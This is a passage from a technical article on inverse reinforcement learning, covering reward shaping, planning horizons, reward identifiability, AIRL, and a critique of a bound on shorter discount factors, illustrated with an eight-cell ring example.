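The theorem is that $R'$ and $R$ have the same optimal policies over an infinite horizon, provided the potential is zero at any terminal state. For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal adds 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back, so going back and forth gains nothing.

The proof takes one line. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation for $Q^*$ and rearranging gives

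$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right].$$

So $Q^* - \Phi$ satisfies the equation for optimal action values under $R'$. The values of all actions in state $s$ shift by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so their order is unchanged.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make the best policy worse under some transition probabilities.

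### One reward for every horizon

The theorem concerns planners with unlimited lookahead. A planner with a short one may well behave differently after shaping, and for one particular potential it behaves perfectly. Take $\Phi = V^*$, the demonstrator's own optimal values. The expected shaped reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is then $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, known as the advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Over $h$ steps the shaped rewards add up to

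$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t\left[R_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t R_t + \gamma^h V^*(s_h) - V^*(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This leaves the true reward for $h$ steps, plus the value of behaving optimally from wherever the path ends, minus the constant $V^*(s_0)$. On average, the first two terms add up to at most $V^*(s_0)$, and they reach it only if every action along the path is optimal. The best possible total is therefore zero at every $h \geq 1$, and planning one step ahead leads to the same choices as planning a thousand steps ahead.

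*Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) proves that shaping a reward with any potential has the same effect, at every finite horizon, as leaving the reward unchanged and adding to each path the potential of its last state.

With one step of lookahead ($h = 1$), the term $-V^*(s)$ doesn't affect the choice of action, because it is the same for every action. The learner can drop it and give the agent a reward of $R + \gamma V^*(s')$ for arriving in $s'$. This is why MacGlashan and Littman expect a one-step reward to have the structure of a value function. At $h = 0$ the learner can't predict $s'$, so its reward must also average over next states, which makes it $Q^*(s,a)$. Even at $h = 6$, the learned reward in their navigation task looked more like the demonstrator's value function than the demonstrator's reward.

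### A ring of eight cells

A small example shows what each kind of reward can and can't do. Eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, form a ring, so cells 7 and 0 are neighbours. An agent can move left, to the next lower number, or right, to the next higher one. Entering cell 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The demonstrator always takes the shortest path to cell 0.

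| Distance from the goal on arrival | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step reward, $R + \gamma V^*(s')$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |

A zero-step learner needs a score for both moves in each of the seven cells where the agent can act, 14 in all. In cell 2, for example, moving left scores 0.9 and moving right 0.729. If someone swaps the controls, an agent following these scores moves away from the goal until it hovers around cell 4, the furthest point. The one-step planner still works after the swap because it predicts where each move leads before it looks up the reward.

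However, the one-step reward suits only a one-step planner. With two steps of lookahead, an agent in cell 1 can finish and score 1, or step away to cell 2 and come back, which scores $0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.62$, so it steps away. In cell 2 the best plan is to return to cell 1 and then finish, for $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$. The agent returns, but then faces the original choice and steps away again, so it never finishes. Like the bicycle's reward, this one rewards approaching the goal but doesn't penalize leaving. Subtracting $V^*(s)$ fixes this, because finishing from cell 1 then scores 0, and stepping away and back scores $-0.19$.

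A one-step learner can't distinguish these two rewards from demonstrations, because both produce the same choices at $h = 1$. They lead to different choices only when used by a planner with a longer horizon.

The full shaped reward also has a weakness, because $V^*$ is specific to one map. Suppose there is a wall between cells 1 and 2, and the agent starts in cell 2. Walking into the wall leaves it where it is, and the only way to the goal is now six steps round the other side. Suppose also that the planner's map includes the wall, but its reward still contains the values from the open ring. By the telescoping sum, a path of $h$ steps that has not reached the goal scores $\gamma^h V^*(s_h) - 0.9$, and one that reaches it on step $k$ scores $\gamma^{k-1} - 0.9$. The table gives the best total the planner can find for each first move.

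| Lookahead | Into the wall | To cell 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.090 | −0.171 | stay |
| 2 | −0.171 | −0.171 | tie |
| 3 | −0.244 | −0.244 | tie |
| 4 | −0.310 | −0.310 | tie |
| 5 | −0.369 | −0.310 | go round |
| 6 | −0.369 | −0.310 | go round |

At $h = 2$ and $h = 3$, the best plans all end in cell 2. Only the end of the path counts, so stepping out and coming back scores the same as standing still. At $h = 4$, the planner can also reach cell 6, which had the same value as cell 2 on the open ring, so starting the detour round the ring ties with staying. From $h = 5$, the detour scores higher. With the true reward alone, every plan of five steps or fewer scores zero, and the detour first scores higher at $h = 6$.

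How the planner breaks ties therefore matters. If it stays put whenever that is among the best options, it remains at the wall for any $h$ up to 4. If it breaks ties at random, the planner with $h = 2$ moves between cells 2 and 3 forever, while the one with $h = 3$ eventually reaches cell 4 and goes around the wall from there.

With the old values, the planner needs one less step of lookahead on the new map, but at $h = 1$ it does worse with them than with the true reward alone. A one-step planner with the true reward moves at random until it reaches the goal, while one with the shaped reward stays at the wall forever.

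### Rewards that make up for a planner's limits

In the walled ring, the old values are too high by 0.31 in cell 2 and 0.15 in cell 3. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) analyse how much lookahead is needed to overcome such errors. Their learner has the true reward (they work with costs) and uses an estimate of the expert's values as the potential. If the estimate is perfect, one step is enough. If it is off by $\varepsilon$, a one-step planner can lose on the order of $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They bound the loss of a policy that is best over $k$ steps by a multiple of $\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, these expressions are $9\varepsilon$ for one step, $1.4\varepsilon$ for five and $0.5\varepsilon$ for ten.

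The bound assumes that a single policy is best over $k$ steps from every state. Such a policy may not exist, because the best action can depend on how many steps are left. The experiments are still consistent with the bound. Sun and colleagues estimated values from an expert's recorded behaviour in simulated control tasks and ran each method 25 times. In the tasks with continuous actions, the one-step learner learned very little, and good performance required a $k$ of about 20% to 30% of the original horizon.

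A designer can also start from the planner's limits and search for the reward that works best under those limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird looking for worms in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird never needs more than eight steps of lookahead to foresee its next meal. For each lookahead from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best mix of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing things the bird had not done recently.

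The mix made no difference at $h = 0$, where the bird acts at random, or at $h = 8$ and above, where a reward only for eating is already optimal. It helped most at the depths in between. At some depths, a bird with the tuned reward did at least as well as one that looked two steps further ahead with the plain reward.

A planner can have limits other than a short horizon. In a second experiment, the bird had unlimited lookahead but couldn't see a worm until it was on top of it. With the plain reward, it ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than a bird moving at random (0.006). The best mix, with weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, raised this to 0.0745. An observer who recovered this reward exactly and took it for the bird's purpose would conclude that the designer cared almost seven times as much about novelty as about food. IRL with a limited planner carries the same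 risk, since some of what it learns as preference may only compensate for the planner's limits.

A reward can also compensate for a planner's limits in ways that end-of-path values cannot. Sorg and colleagues' 2011 paper shows that for a planner that searches every branch, adding $V^*$ at the end of each path fully corrects a short horizon, and no other reward can do better. But a planner that samples a few outcomes makes errors all along the path. A potential affects only the end of a path, whereas a general reward can differ between two paths that start and end in the same places. In the paper's experiments with sampling planners, tuned rewards beat the best end-of-path values.

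### Copying with an unlimited horizon

Lengthening the horizon makes the true reward a possible answer without ruling out the others, so the learned reward need not approach the true one as the horizon grows. MacGlashan and Littman write only that with a large enough horizon, the best reward "may in fact be" the true one. On the open ring, the true reward can explain the shortest routes when $h \geq 3$. (Both directions are equally good in cell 4, so the planner's horizon doesn't need to reach the goal from there.) The shaped reward also explains these routes at each of those horizons.

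One of those other answers is pure copying. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and define the reward as

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s).$$

Suppose the learner uses the smoothed maximum of maximum-entropy IRL. With one step of lookahead, the action value is $r(s,a)$ itself, and the Boltzmann formula turns it back into $\pi(a \mid s)$. The state value is

$$V^1(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta r(s,a)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log 1 = 0.$$

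Every state has a value of zero, so the second step of lookahead adds nothing: $Q^2(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \times 0$. The same is true of every later step, so the planner reproduces $\pi$ at every horizon, including an infinite one. It also reproduces $\pi$ under any dynamics, because the transition probabilities only multiply zeros.

Suppose the demonstrator in cell 2 of the ring moves left 98% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the reward is $-0.02$ for left and $-3.91$ for right. A planner using this reward and looking a hundred steps ahead will also move left 98% of the time, even after someone builds the wall.

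Tree-search RHIRL averages over actions where maximum-entropy IRL takes a smoothed maximum, so it needs a small correction. The average of $r$ under $\pi$ is $-H(\pi)/\beta$, where $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)$ is the entropy, which measures how random the choice of action is in state $s$. Adding $H(\pi)/\beta$ to the reward brings every state's value back to zero, and the result is the same.

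The log-policy reward and the true reward belong to one large family. According to a theorem in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one can pick any value for each state, and there is exactly one reward that produces both those values and the policy $\pi$. With $v$ for the chosen values, it is

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

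Setting $v = 0$ gives the copying reward, and setting $v$ to the demonstrator's smoothed values gives the true reward. The two differ only by shaping, so no amount of data from one environment can separate them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this conclusion from finite state spaces to much more general ones, including continuous spaces. Xu and colleagues derive a similar formula for demonstrators who never choose randomly, in which a penalty on the actions the demonstrator did not take replaces the log-probabilities.

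The learned reward depends on the reward class as well as the horizon. If the class contains every function of state and action, the learner can fit the demonstrations as closely as any classifier, at any horizon, without learning a goal. If the class contains only weighted sums of a few cell colours, the reward can't encode a separate preference for every state. The planner then has to produce most of the behaviour, and a longer horizon makes the learner more likely to learn a goal.

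### Rewards that depend only on the state

The log-policy reward also turns up in practice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL, which trains two components against each other. A classifier tries to tell demonstrated actions from the learner's own, and the learner adjusts its policy to make that impossible. For each action, the classifier puts the probability that it came from the demonstrator at

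$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $f$ is the function that will serve as the reward. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the classifier can only guess, so $D$ is one half everywhere. This requires $e^f = \pi$, or $f = \log\pi$. AIRL in this form has no short planning horizon, and it still ends up with the copying reward. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the dynamics of the training environment.

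To fix this, they write $f$ as $g(s) + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $g$ depends only on the current state. The potential $\Phi$ can then absorb the shaping, and $g$ is kept as the reward. If the true reward also depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the environment meets one further condition, $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant.

In one test, an agent had to reach a target in a small maze after a wall had moved from one side to the other. Only the agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached it consistently. Rewards that depended on both states and actions led the agent along the old path, which was now blocked. In another test, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. Retraining with the state-only reward gave an average score of 130 over five runs, compared with $-59$ for reusing a copied policy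 and 316 for training on the true reward.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can make imitation less faithful. When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL with an unrestricted reward scored 1,840 on a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, slightly more than the expert. With a state-only reward it scored 892, probably because such a reward can't penalize the actions themselves, for example for the effort they take.

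The further condition is that all states must be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them. The open ring fails this condition because every step takes the agent between an even cell and an odd one, so no even cell is linked to an odd cell.

Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus 0.9 for every step that begins in cell 2, 4 or 6, and minus 1 for every step that begins in an odd cell. This addition depends only on the current state. On the open ring it is also a form of shaping, with a potential of 1 on odd cells and 0 on even ones, so no demonstration there can reveal it. Once the wall is built, an agent in cell 2 can walk into it forever and collect 0.9 each time. That is worth 9 in total, against 0.59 for going round to the goal, so even a planner with an unlimited horizon will stay at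 the wall.

If the demonstrator had been able to stand still during training, that action would have linked odd and even cells, and this reward would have been inconsistent with the data. An action the demonstrator has little reason to use can still matter, because the choice not to use it provides information about the reward.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

Watching the same demonstrator under different dynamics can also rule out copying. Someone who moves left from cell 2 on the open ring and right on the walled one can't be following a single table of log-probabilities. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward is the same in both.

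*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping built for one discount factor stops being neutral at another. Suppose a learner on the ring assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ and gives cell 4 a potential of 1 and every other cell 0. Entering cell 4 then adds 0.9 to the reward, and leaving it on the next step subtracts 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the two cancel after discounting. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the visit adds $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, which favors visiting the cell, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it subtracts 0.09.

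How much a learner gains from a second environment depends on where it differs from the first. For rewards on cells and actions, perfect knowledge of a Boltzmann demonstrator's behaviour on the open ring leaves seven numbers free, one potential for each cell except the goal. Perfect knowledge of its behaviour on the walled ring as well adds only one constraint, that cells 1 and 2 have equal potentials. Six numbers remain free, because the wall changes the outcome of just two moves, one on each side of it. If the second environment were a slippery ring, where every move failed half the time, the same calculation would leave only one number free. A learner may therefore gain very little information about a driver's goal from a single road closure, even if it records exactly what the driver does.

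Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) point out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the situation is worse with a finite number of demonstrations. They describe a task with two states in which the expert wants to be in one of them. Actions have no effect in the first environment and a very small effect in the second. Although the two environments together are enough in theory to identify the reward, the exact opposite of the true reward makes the experts in both look almost optimal. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent optimizing this reversed reward moves away from the state the expert wanted.

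Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are, based on the angles between their sets of possible shapings. If the environments differ enough, a reward that nearly explains the experts' behavior in both also works nearly as well as the true one in any new environment. With a single environment, they can guarantee this only for small changes to the dynamics.

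If the learner can choose the environments, it can look for informative ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses from a fixed set of possible dynamics. For example, a robotics lab may be able to change an object's mass or friction easily but need a skilled operator for each demonstration. The learner first asks for demonstrations under each of the dynamics in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always picks the dynamics under which the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

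In their experiments, this learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. In theory, its worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, regardless of how many dynamics are available. The guarantee covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features and assumes the learner knows how noisy the expert's choices are. Villin and colleagues show that if the learner has the noise level wrong, the guarantee still holds with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed model.

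## Why can a horizon shorter than the expert's match the expert better?

In the 2025 version of their paper on the effective horizon, Xu and colleagues argue that when demonstrations are few, a learner can match the demonstrator, called the expert in this literature, more closely by using a smaller discount factor than the expert's, and so a shorter horizon, even if it knows the expert's discount factor. They attribute this to overfitting, or fitting accidents of the data that do not hold elsewhere. Among a great many policies, some will match a few demonstrations and go wrong everywhere else, and a shorter horizon, they argue, leaves the learner fewer policies to choose from. Their experiments support the effect, but their proof does not establish this explanation.

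### Planning with an estimated model

The argument is modelled on earlier work about planning. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that knows the reward but has to estimate the transition probabilities from $n$ samples of each action in each state. The agent plans with the estimated model and a discount factor $\gamma$ that it chooses. Its score is the value of the resulting policy in the real environment, under the true discount factor.

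Jiang and colleagues hold the reward fixed and count the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, so there is exactly one such policy, provided no state has actions tied for the best immediate reward. Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the set. They prove this by adding a chance that each action does nothing, which offsets the higher $\gamma$. For example, if every action has an 89% chance of doing nothing, a planner with $\gamma = 0.9$ makes the same choices as a planner with $\gamma = 0.5$ in the original world. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the count reaches at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

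Their bound on the agent's loss is the sum of two terms. The first falls to zero as $\gamma$ rises to its true value. The second grows with $\gamma$ and the number of policies, and shrinks as the amount of data $n$ grows. An intermediate $\gamma$ should therefore be best, and the best value should rise with $n$.

Jiang and colleagues found both patterns in 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent had between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps each. The best $\gamma$ rose on average with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99. They also tested a planner that had an accurate simulator but could sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories before each decision. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

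If the model is accurate and the planner exact, the only benefit of a shorter horizon is less computation, and it comes with some loss of reward. Jiang, Singh and Tewari examine this case in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* and identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss.

### A bound for learned rewards

In IRL the learner usually knows the transition probabilities and has to infer the reward. Xu and colleagues consider an expert who always takes the same action in a given state and is optimal for the true reward $R_0$ and discount factor $\gamma_0$. The learner sees $N$ independent pairs of a state and the expert's action there. It infers a reward $\hat R$ and follows the policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for $\hat R$ and its own discount factor, $\hat\gamma \le \gamma_0$. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability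 at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_s\left[V^{E}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)\right] \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}}_{\text{estimation term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}}_{\text{foresight term}}.$$

The left side is the learner's loss in the state where it does worst. $V^E$ and $V^{\hat\pi}$ are the values of the expert's and the learner's policies, both under $R_0$ and $\gamma_0$. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. $\Pi_{\hat\gamma}$ is the set of policies that can be optimal at $\hat\gamma$, and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the size of that set.

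The estimation term represents the error from inferring a reward from limited data. It falls as $N$ grows and rises with $\hat\gamma$. The foresight term represents the error from planning with $\hat\gamma$ instead of $\gamma_0$, and it is zero when the two are equal.

The proof has four steps:

1. Describe every reward that makes a given policy optimal. Each one consists of a penalty on the actions the policy does not take, plus a shaping term.
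2. Compare the rewards that fit the expert's true policy with those that fit a policy estimated from the data. Bound the gap between them by the mistakes in the estimated policy.
3. Bound those mistakes using $N$ and the number of policies.
4. Convert the error in the reward into a loss of value, and add the cost of planning with the wrong discount factor.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, with 100 states and 100 samples. Suppose also that $\Pi_{\hat\gamma}$ contains only one policy, which makes the bound as small as possible.

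| $\hat\gamma$ | Estimation term | Foresight term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 99.00 | 99.4 |
| 0.22 | 0.64 | 98.72 | 99.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 98.00 | 99.6 |
| 0.9 | 38.99 | 90.00 | 129.0 |
| 0.99 | 3,899 | 0 | 3,899 |

(The theorem as printed has $2\delta$ in place of $\delta$, although its derivation ends with $\delta$. With $2\delta$, the bound at 0.9 is 127.)

With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's value cannot exceed 100, so neither can the loss. The bound is uninformative at $\hat\gamma = 0.9$, and even at its minimum, near $\hat\gamma = 0.22$, it rules out almost nothing. The bound suggests that a learner with little data should use a smaller discount factor, but it cannot be used to predict which one.

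It also greatly overstates how much data a learner needs. Even with a single policy in the class, $N$ would have to reach about 600,000 before the minimum rose to $\gamma_0$. But an expert who always takes the same action in a given state reveals the whole policy after one visit to each of the 100 states.

A learned reward can compensate for a short horizon. With the expert's action values $Q^*$ as the reward, the loss at $\hat\gamma = 0$ is zero, even though the foresight term alone is 99. The term is so large because it is based on the assumption that a learner with a small $\hat\gamma$ plans with a reward close to the true one.

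### Counting policies

The overfitting explanation depends on $|\Pi_\gamma|$ growing with $\gamma$. Under Definition 3.1, a policy is in $\Pi_\gamma$ if it is optimal for some reward that has a single best immediate action in each state. By Theorem 4.5, every policy in $\Pi_\gamma$ stays in it as $\gamma$ grows. The set contains one policy at $\gamma = 0$ and, under conditions the theorem calls mild, at least $(|A|-1)^{|S|-1}|S|$ policies as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

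The claim about $\gamma = 0$ is false under this definition. For any deterministic policy $\pi$, let the reward be 1 if $a = \pi(s)$ and 0 otherwise. This reward has a single best action in each state, and $\pi$ is optimal for it at every $\gamma$, including 0, because it earns the maximum reward on every step. Every $\Pi_\gamma$ therefore contains all deterministic policies, of which there are $9^{100}$ with 100 states and nine actions. Jiang and colleagues had warned that, in their own setting, every policy could be optimal at every $\gamma$ if the reward could vary along with the transitions.

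In the appendix, Xu and colleagues argue that a reward with a unique best action in each state has a unique optimal policy at $\gamma = 0$. This is true for each reward, but different rewards can have different best actions. The claim holds if the definition also requires all the rewards to share the same best immediate action in each state. Xu and colleagues hint at this condition in the 2023 version, where they require a "fixed state-action pair" for each state. But then the learner has to know in advance which action has the highest immediate reward in every state, which is part of what IRL is meant to find out.

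Even with this repair, the count doesn't grow gradually. Xu and colleagues start from a reward for which $\pi$ is optimal at $\gamma$ and construct another for which it is optimal at a larger $\gamma'$. In simplified form, they subtract

$$\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{\gamma'}\right)V^\pi(s)$$

from the reward of every action in state $s$, where $V^\pi$ is the value of $\pi$ under the original reward and $\gamma$. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best immediate action stays the same. The construction works equally well if $\gamma'$ is smaller than $\gamma$, as long as it is above zero. It follows that $\Pi_\gamma$ is the same set for every $\gamma$ above zero.

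The ring of eight cells illustrates this. The agent has two moves in each of seven cells, so there are 128 deterministic policies. Suppose that moving left always has the higher immediate reward. At $\gamma = 0$, only the policy that always moves left can be optimal. The same 120 policies can be optimal at $\gamma = 0.01$ and at $\gamma = 0.99$. The other eight move right from all four odd-numbered cells. The smaller discount factor rules out no additional policies because larger differences in reward can make up for it.

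If the size of rewards were limited, the discount factor would affect which policies can be optimal. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best immediate action must earn at least 0.5 more than any other. Then, while $\gamma$ is below one third, only the policy that always takes the best immediate action can be optimal. Theorem 4.5 does not require a minimum margin.

### From estimated policies to estimated rewards

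Step 2 of the proof has a separate problem. Theorem 4.4 states that some reward that fits the estimated policy lies close to the true reward. To prove it, Xu and colleagues need to turn a shaping term built for $\gamma_0$ into one that works at $\hat\gamma$. They look for values $\hat V$ that satisfy

$$(E-\hat\gamma P)\hat V = (E-\gamma_0 P)V,$$

where $E$ copies the value of a state to each of its actions, and $P$ averages the values of the next states. In the appendix, they solve this with the inverse of $E - \hat\gamma P$. With 100 states and nine actions, that matrix has 900 rows and 100 columns, and only a square matrix can have the inverse they need. The equation amounts to 900 conditions on 100 unknowns, which usually have no solution.

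If $\hat\gamma = \gamma_0$, then $\hat V = V$ is a solution and the problem disappears. This is enough for Theorem 4.4 as worded, which requires only that a suitable $\hat\gamma$ exist. But the final bound needs the result to hold for every $\hat\gamma$, and it can fail when $\hat\gamma \neq \gamma_0$.

The earlier choice between a reward of 5 now and a reward of 100 on the fifth step shows that the result does not hold at every $\hat\gamma$, even if the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly. An expert with $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ waits for the 100. For the result to hold at $\hat\gamma = 0.4$, the true reward would have to fit this behaviour at that discount factor. But the later reward is then worth only 2.56, so a planner with the true reward takes the 5.

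Step 3 bounds a quantity that is always zero. That quantity counts only cases in which the estimated policy includes an action the expert would not take. This never happens, however little data the learner has, because it copies actions it has seen a consistent expert take. The learner's real difficulty is with states it has not seen, where any action is consistent with the data. The true reward is still among the candidates, but the proof does not ensure that the learner picks it or one like it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that IRL algorithms select a single reward by their own criteria, and that this reward's error may differ from the bound for the whole set.

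Two smaller slips affect the shape of the bound. In the main text, the threshold for the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, but in the appendix it grows with $\sqrt N$. Both versions hold only because the quantity they bound is always zero, so neither shows how fast a learner improves with data. Also, Theorem 4.4 limits the penalties in the reward to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma_0)$, but the next step uses the smaller $R_{\max}/(1-\hat\gamma)$. With the larger limit and a fixed number of policies, the bound would be lowest at one end of the range of $\hat\gamma$, not in between.

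Step 4 is sound. For non-negative rewards and $\hat\gamma \le \gamma_0$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\hat\gamma}\max_{s,a}\left|R_0(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)\right|$$

plus the foresight term. The factor in front is 20 at $\hat\gamma = 0.9$ and 200 at $\hat\gamma = 0.99$, so a planner with a long horizon can turn a small error in the reward into a large loss. This is a valid reason to be careful with long horizons when the reward is uncertain, and it doesn't depend on counting policies. It does not establish that a shorter horizon makes the learned reward more accurate.

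### What the experiments found

Because the proof has these gaps, the case for a shorter horizon rests mainly on the experiments. Xu and colleagues used four tasks with nine actions per state and a 10% chance of a random move, and generated ten environments for each task.

| Task | Grid | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of four random goals, 0 elsewhere |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of six random goals, 0 elsewhere |
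| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 on an object, depending on its outer colour, 0 elsewhere |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, 0 or −1, depending on the distance to objects of each colour |

They tested two IRL algorithms. LP-IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrated actions outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. It does this with linear programming, a method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and can give each state any reward within a fixed range. MaxEnt-IRL, the maximum-entropy method, restricts the reward to a weighted sum of state features. In the LP-IRL tests, the expert's true discount factor was 0.99. The MaxEnt-IRL tests used a fixed number of steps without discounting, and the expert's true horizon was 20 steps.

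For each learned policy, the researchers counted the states in which its action differed from the expert's, including states the learner had never seen. With limited data, the number of errors usually fell and then rose sharply as the horizon grew. The best horizon was shorter than the expert's in all four tasks, for both algorithms and at every amount of data.

With plenty of data, LP-IRL made few errors even at very small discount factors, and it made more as the discount factor grew. MaxEnt-IRL still needed an intermediate horizon. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to LP-IRL's rewards, which are flexible enough to match the expert's actions state by state, unlike MaxEnt-IRL's weighted sum of features.

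The best discount factor was high when data were very scarce, fell steeply as the learner saw more data, and then gradually rose again. The bound can account for the rise, since its estimation term shrinks with more data, but not for the fall. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few samples the learner makes many mistakes regardless, and a long horizon lets it extend what it has seen to nearby states. This is plausible, but it nearly reverses the overfitting argument, because it implies that a longer horizon can help a learner generalize from little data.

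The experimental design may also have favoured short horizons. LP-IRL normally requires the expert's whole policy. To run it on partial data, Xu and colleagues set all transition probabilities from unvisited states to zero when estimating the expert's behaviour, as if the episode ended there. A higher discount factor gives more weight to later steps, and so to these artificial endings, which could explain some of the increase in errors.

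The MaxEnt-IRL experiments used newly generated demonstrations for each horizon and kept the total number of demonstrated states fixed. With 100 states, a learner with a horizon of 20 would get five trajectories, while one with a horizon of 5 would get 20 trajectories. The shorter horizon therefore came with more varied starting points. In practice the demonstrations usually already exist, so shortening the learner's horizon adds no new starting points.

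The measure of success treats a harmless difference from the expert, such as taking another equally short route, the same as walking away from the goal, whereas the theorem concerns lost reward. It also tests agreement with the expert only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. A policy that copied the expert in every state would make no errors, even if its reward became useless after someone built a wall. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how closely a policy matches the expert, including in unvisited states, but not about what happens when the goal moves or the dynamics change.

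### Choosing the horizon by cross-validation

In practice a learner doesn't know the expert's discount factor, let alone the best one to use in its place. Xu and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate on data withheld from training. For LP-IRL the procedure is:

1. Put 80% of the demonstrated state-action pairs in a training set and 20% in a validation set.
2. Draw 20 discount factors at random between 0 and $\gamma_0$.
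3. Learn a reward from the training set with each one, and compute the policy that is optimal for that reward and discount factor.
4. Keep the discount factor whose policy makes the fewest errors on the validation set.

They compared the result with an "oracle" that trained on all the demonstrations and chose its discount factor by checking every state against the expert's policy. The two had nearly the same error in all four tasks. For both algorithms, the selected horizons also produced fewer errors than the expert's own horizon.

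Jiang and colleagues had found a similar result for planning. No fixed discount factor was best for every amount of data, but three-fold cross-validation (three rounds, each withholding a different third of the data) came close to the best one each time. They warn that their validation scores are biased because they estimate a policy's value in a model built from the small validation set. Comparing predicted actions with an expert's avoids this problem.

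Cross-validation in IRL requires a full run of the algorithm for each candidate discount factor, and very small validation sets can't separate the candidates well. With 20 demonstrated pairs, only four are left for validation, so there are five possible error counts and many discount factors will tie. All visits to a state should go into the same set, because otherwise the learner can get a good score by remembering what the expert did there.

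The selected discount factor does not estimate how far ahead the expert plans, because the expert's discount factor was always 0.99 in these experiments, while the best value for the learner rose and fell with the amount of data. Learning the discount factor along with the reward also leaves more rewards compatible with the data. Yao, Doshi-Velez and Engelhardt note this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* for experts who share a reward but plan over different horizons.

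### Why copying still failed in the navigation task

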